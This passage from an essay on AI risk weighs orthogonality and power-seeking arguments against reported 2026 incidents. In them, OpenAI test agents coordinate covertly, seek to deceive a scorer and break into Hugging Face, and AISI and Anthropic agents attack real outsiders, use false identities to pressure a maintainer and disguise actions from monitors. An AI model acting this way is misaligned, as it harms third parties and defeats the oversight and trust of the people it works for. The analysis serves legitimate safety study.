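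Crook's example is a network that recommends videos and receives a reward for the time people spend watching. It has no body and acts only when somebody opens the site, so users do not treat it as an opponent. But it may receive more reward when they act against goals they have thought about, such as getting enough sleep, even if it has no information about those goals.

This comes close to a distinct danger, because the system works as designed, need not be meant to hurt anyone and has no general understanding. The harm is harder to establish, because researchers would have to separate the network's effect from people's existing habits. A company that profits from long viewing has also chosen the system's objective, even if it did not intend the consequences.

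### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) examined the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They argued that the first premise relies on general intelligence and the second on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A generally intelligent machine could also think about whether its goal was worth pursuing. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow, and if it means the same thing in both, they thought at least one premise is false. This is a more careful form of Brooks's objection to the paper-clip machine.

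Defenders of the standard argument have two main replies. The first is that an agent can think about a goal without giving it up, just as a person can understand a moral argument and remain unmoved. If so, the orthogonality thesis may hold for general intelligence too. The second is that instrumental intelligence is enough to make a machine dangerous, because one that was very good at research, persuasion and hacking might escape control even if it never questioned its goal.

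Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* supports the second reply. His argument concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that he does not assume a specific level of intelligence. The danger arises because money, computers and freedom of action are useful for many different goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this does not mean every capable system must seek power.

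In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if its use would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. This definition concerns effects, so a technology could meet it without thinking like a person or being good at everything.

These accounts answer Müller and Cannon's objection, but they do not all describe unintelligent machines. Carlsmith's systems need a good understanding of the world, so the danger they pose is close to the familiar one of a machine with human-like intelligence. Critch and Krueger's definition more easily includes limited systems, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a prepotent one.

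Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that existing AI can increase the risk of a catastrophe that starts elsewhere, for instance if competition over AI makes war between two states more likely. They draw on a distinction between accidents, misuse and structural risks. Structural risks arise when a technology changes the conditions under which people act, and they can arise even when every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

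Müller and Cannon accepted that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They rejected the argument that depends on superintelligence, so their objection does not count against Wiener's original worry.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 agent records and more than 70,000 messages and files.

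OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a known weakness in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness. The test's developers estimated that about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible, which they had not intended.

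The investigators traced the break-in through these steps:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on July 8 some began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store.
2. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.
3. The agents' recorded reasoning, based on a paper about ExploitGym, assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They began looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.
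4. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part.

The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not included. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons recorded by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

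| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computer systems or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the first row is consistent with the rest of their evidence. The third row is a small example of what Carlsmith describes, since the agents sought access that could serve many purposes. It does not show that they valued access for its own sake.

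OpenAI gave the agents the final goal of passing the test. Nobody told them to contact one another, study the scorer or attack Hugging Face. Samuel had allowed for lesser goals, but he thought a machine would derive them by rules its programmer had specified. These agents instead developed their ways of choosing lesser goals through a training procedure that OpenAI's programmers had specified.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, though they had not been instructed to. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour, but the investigation did not cover the training. If this explanation is right, the behaviour came from people, as Samuel would have expected, although nobody wanted it here.

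The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Recognizing this very rarely stopped them. At least one agent, quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, judged another agent's actions malicious and refused to take part.

OpenAI replaced the software store on July 6 after agents misused it, but Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they rebuilt their message board by another route two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face did not shut them out until July 13, about two days after the main attack began.

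Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Her claim goes well beyond the evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a first failure to a lasting catastrophe must be supported separately, including the claim that attempts to intervene would fail. The agents got into private data, but they did not find a general way to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face removed them.

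The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, and the investigators spent six days on its premises. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem later that month. It ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models between July 25 and 28, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In 10 runs, agents acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

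In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI had asked the agent to complete a cybersecurity challenge and had not told it to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". The agent was again pursuing a goal that people had given it, but it came up with the false identities and chose the victim itself.

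### How far the test conditions explain the incidents

A defender of Samuel can fairly say that people caused these incidents. OpenAI set impossible tasks and failed to isolate its agents. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Both switched off cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Wijk and colleagues thought these filters would probably have blocked much of the Hugging Face attack.

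Three incidents at Anthropic are stronger evidence for this view. According to Help Net Security, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside firm had misconfigured the test. At first, the models could reasonably treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise.

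The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and continued. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that it was on the live internet, then went back to concluding that everything was simulated. A newer internal model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The test conditions alone do not easily explain this difference, or why two of the seven models in AISI's runs carried out all the unauthorised actions. The conditions gave the models an opportunity, and something about the models affected whether they took it.

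Cotra also doubted that better test security would be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she called focusing only on it a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives would look for the remaining gaps. The agents' return to OpenAI's rebuilt software store fits this forecast. There were also earlier cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents by May in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

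### What AISI found in October

AISI published a further investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had attacked the maintainer because it mistook them for a simulated person.

During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the model submitted the harmful code and added evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

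With about four added pieces of evidence that a real person would suffer, Mythos 5's output more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside its task. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section prohibiting attacks, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI system because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks, but had only indirect evidence about the cause.

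They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, for the runs where it didn't, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
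| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome the obstacles. Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

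Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, so the problem may be fixable. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would remain when the models believed a situation was real.

These results also bear on Müller and Cannon's argument. If a machine's ability to judge its goals kept it from pursuing harmful ones, Mythos 5 should have stopped when it could say that an attack would hurt a real person. A defender of the argument could reply that the model did not really understand what it said, or that it considered the harm only when asked. The second reply has some support, because only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs across the models tested contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

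### Comparison with faulty automation

The incidents involved ordinary faults, such as impossible tasks and a software store that let separate agents communicate. A defender of Samuel could add that the agents were faulty too, since their developers wanted them to stay within their instructions.

But an ordinary program given an impossible task would usually have stopped or reported an error. Because the agents were skilled, the same fault led to an attack on another company. They also made the fault harder to correct by finding a new way to communicate after OpenAI removed the old one.

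Their performance also made the fault harder to find. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions that an agent had disguised, though all the examples they saw were small experiments. Anthropic concluded from its own incident that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. In these cases, learning and high performance made a bad instruction harder to detect or stop, a possibility that Wiener's bottle factory example had left open.

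### Comparison with deliberate misuse

OpenAI and AISI had both asked for hacking, but only within a test, and nobody at either organization wanted an attack on an outsider. If they were careless in removing safeguards or giving agents too much access, they are partly responsible, but the incidents were still not misuse. A criminal could direct the same abilities at a chosen victim, but the July attacks resulted from choices that the agents made.

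### Comparison with human-like intelligence

The incidents in this period fit the definition of a distinct danger less well because the systems showed some general understanding. The agents at OpenAI divided up work, concealed some actions and recorded that the attack was outside their task. Mythos 5 could often identify its target as a real person.

The agents still fell well short of full human-like intelligence. Hundreds of them attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent give a reason for altering its records, the reason was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Most human test-takers who found an impossible question would consider telling the examiner, and would not need a rule against breaking into another company. This is an extreme form of jagged ability, in which a system can describe a harm correctly and then act as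 if the description did not matter.

The boat-racing agent meets every part of the definition except harm. Crook's recommender system may meet all of it, if it does as much damage as he thinks. The incidents of July 2026 are the best evidence of serious harm, but the machines involved had some of the relevant understanding and seldom acted on it. To cover these incidents, the definition would have to include machines that do not reliably act on what they understand.
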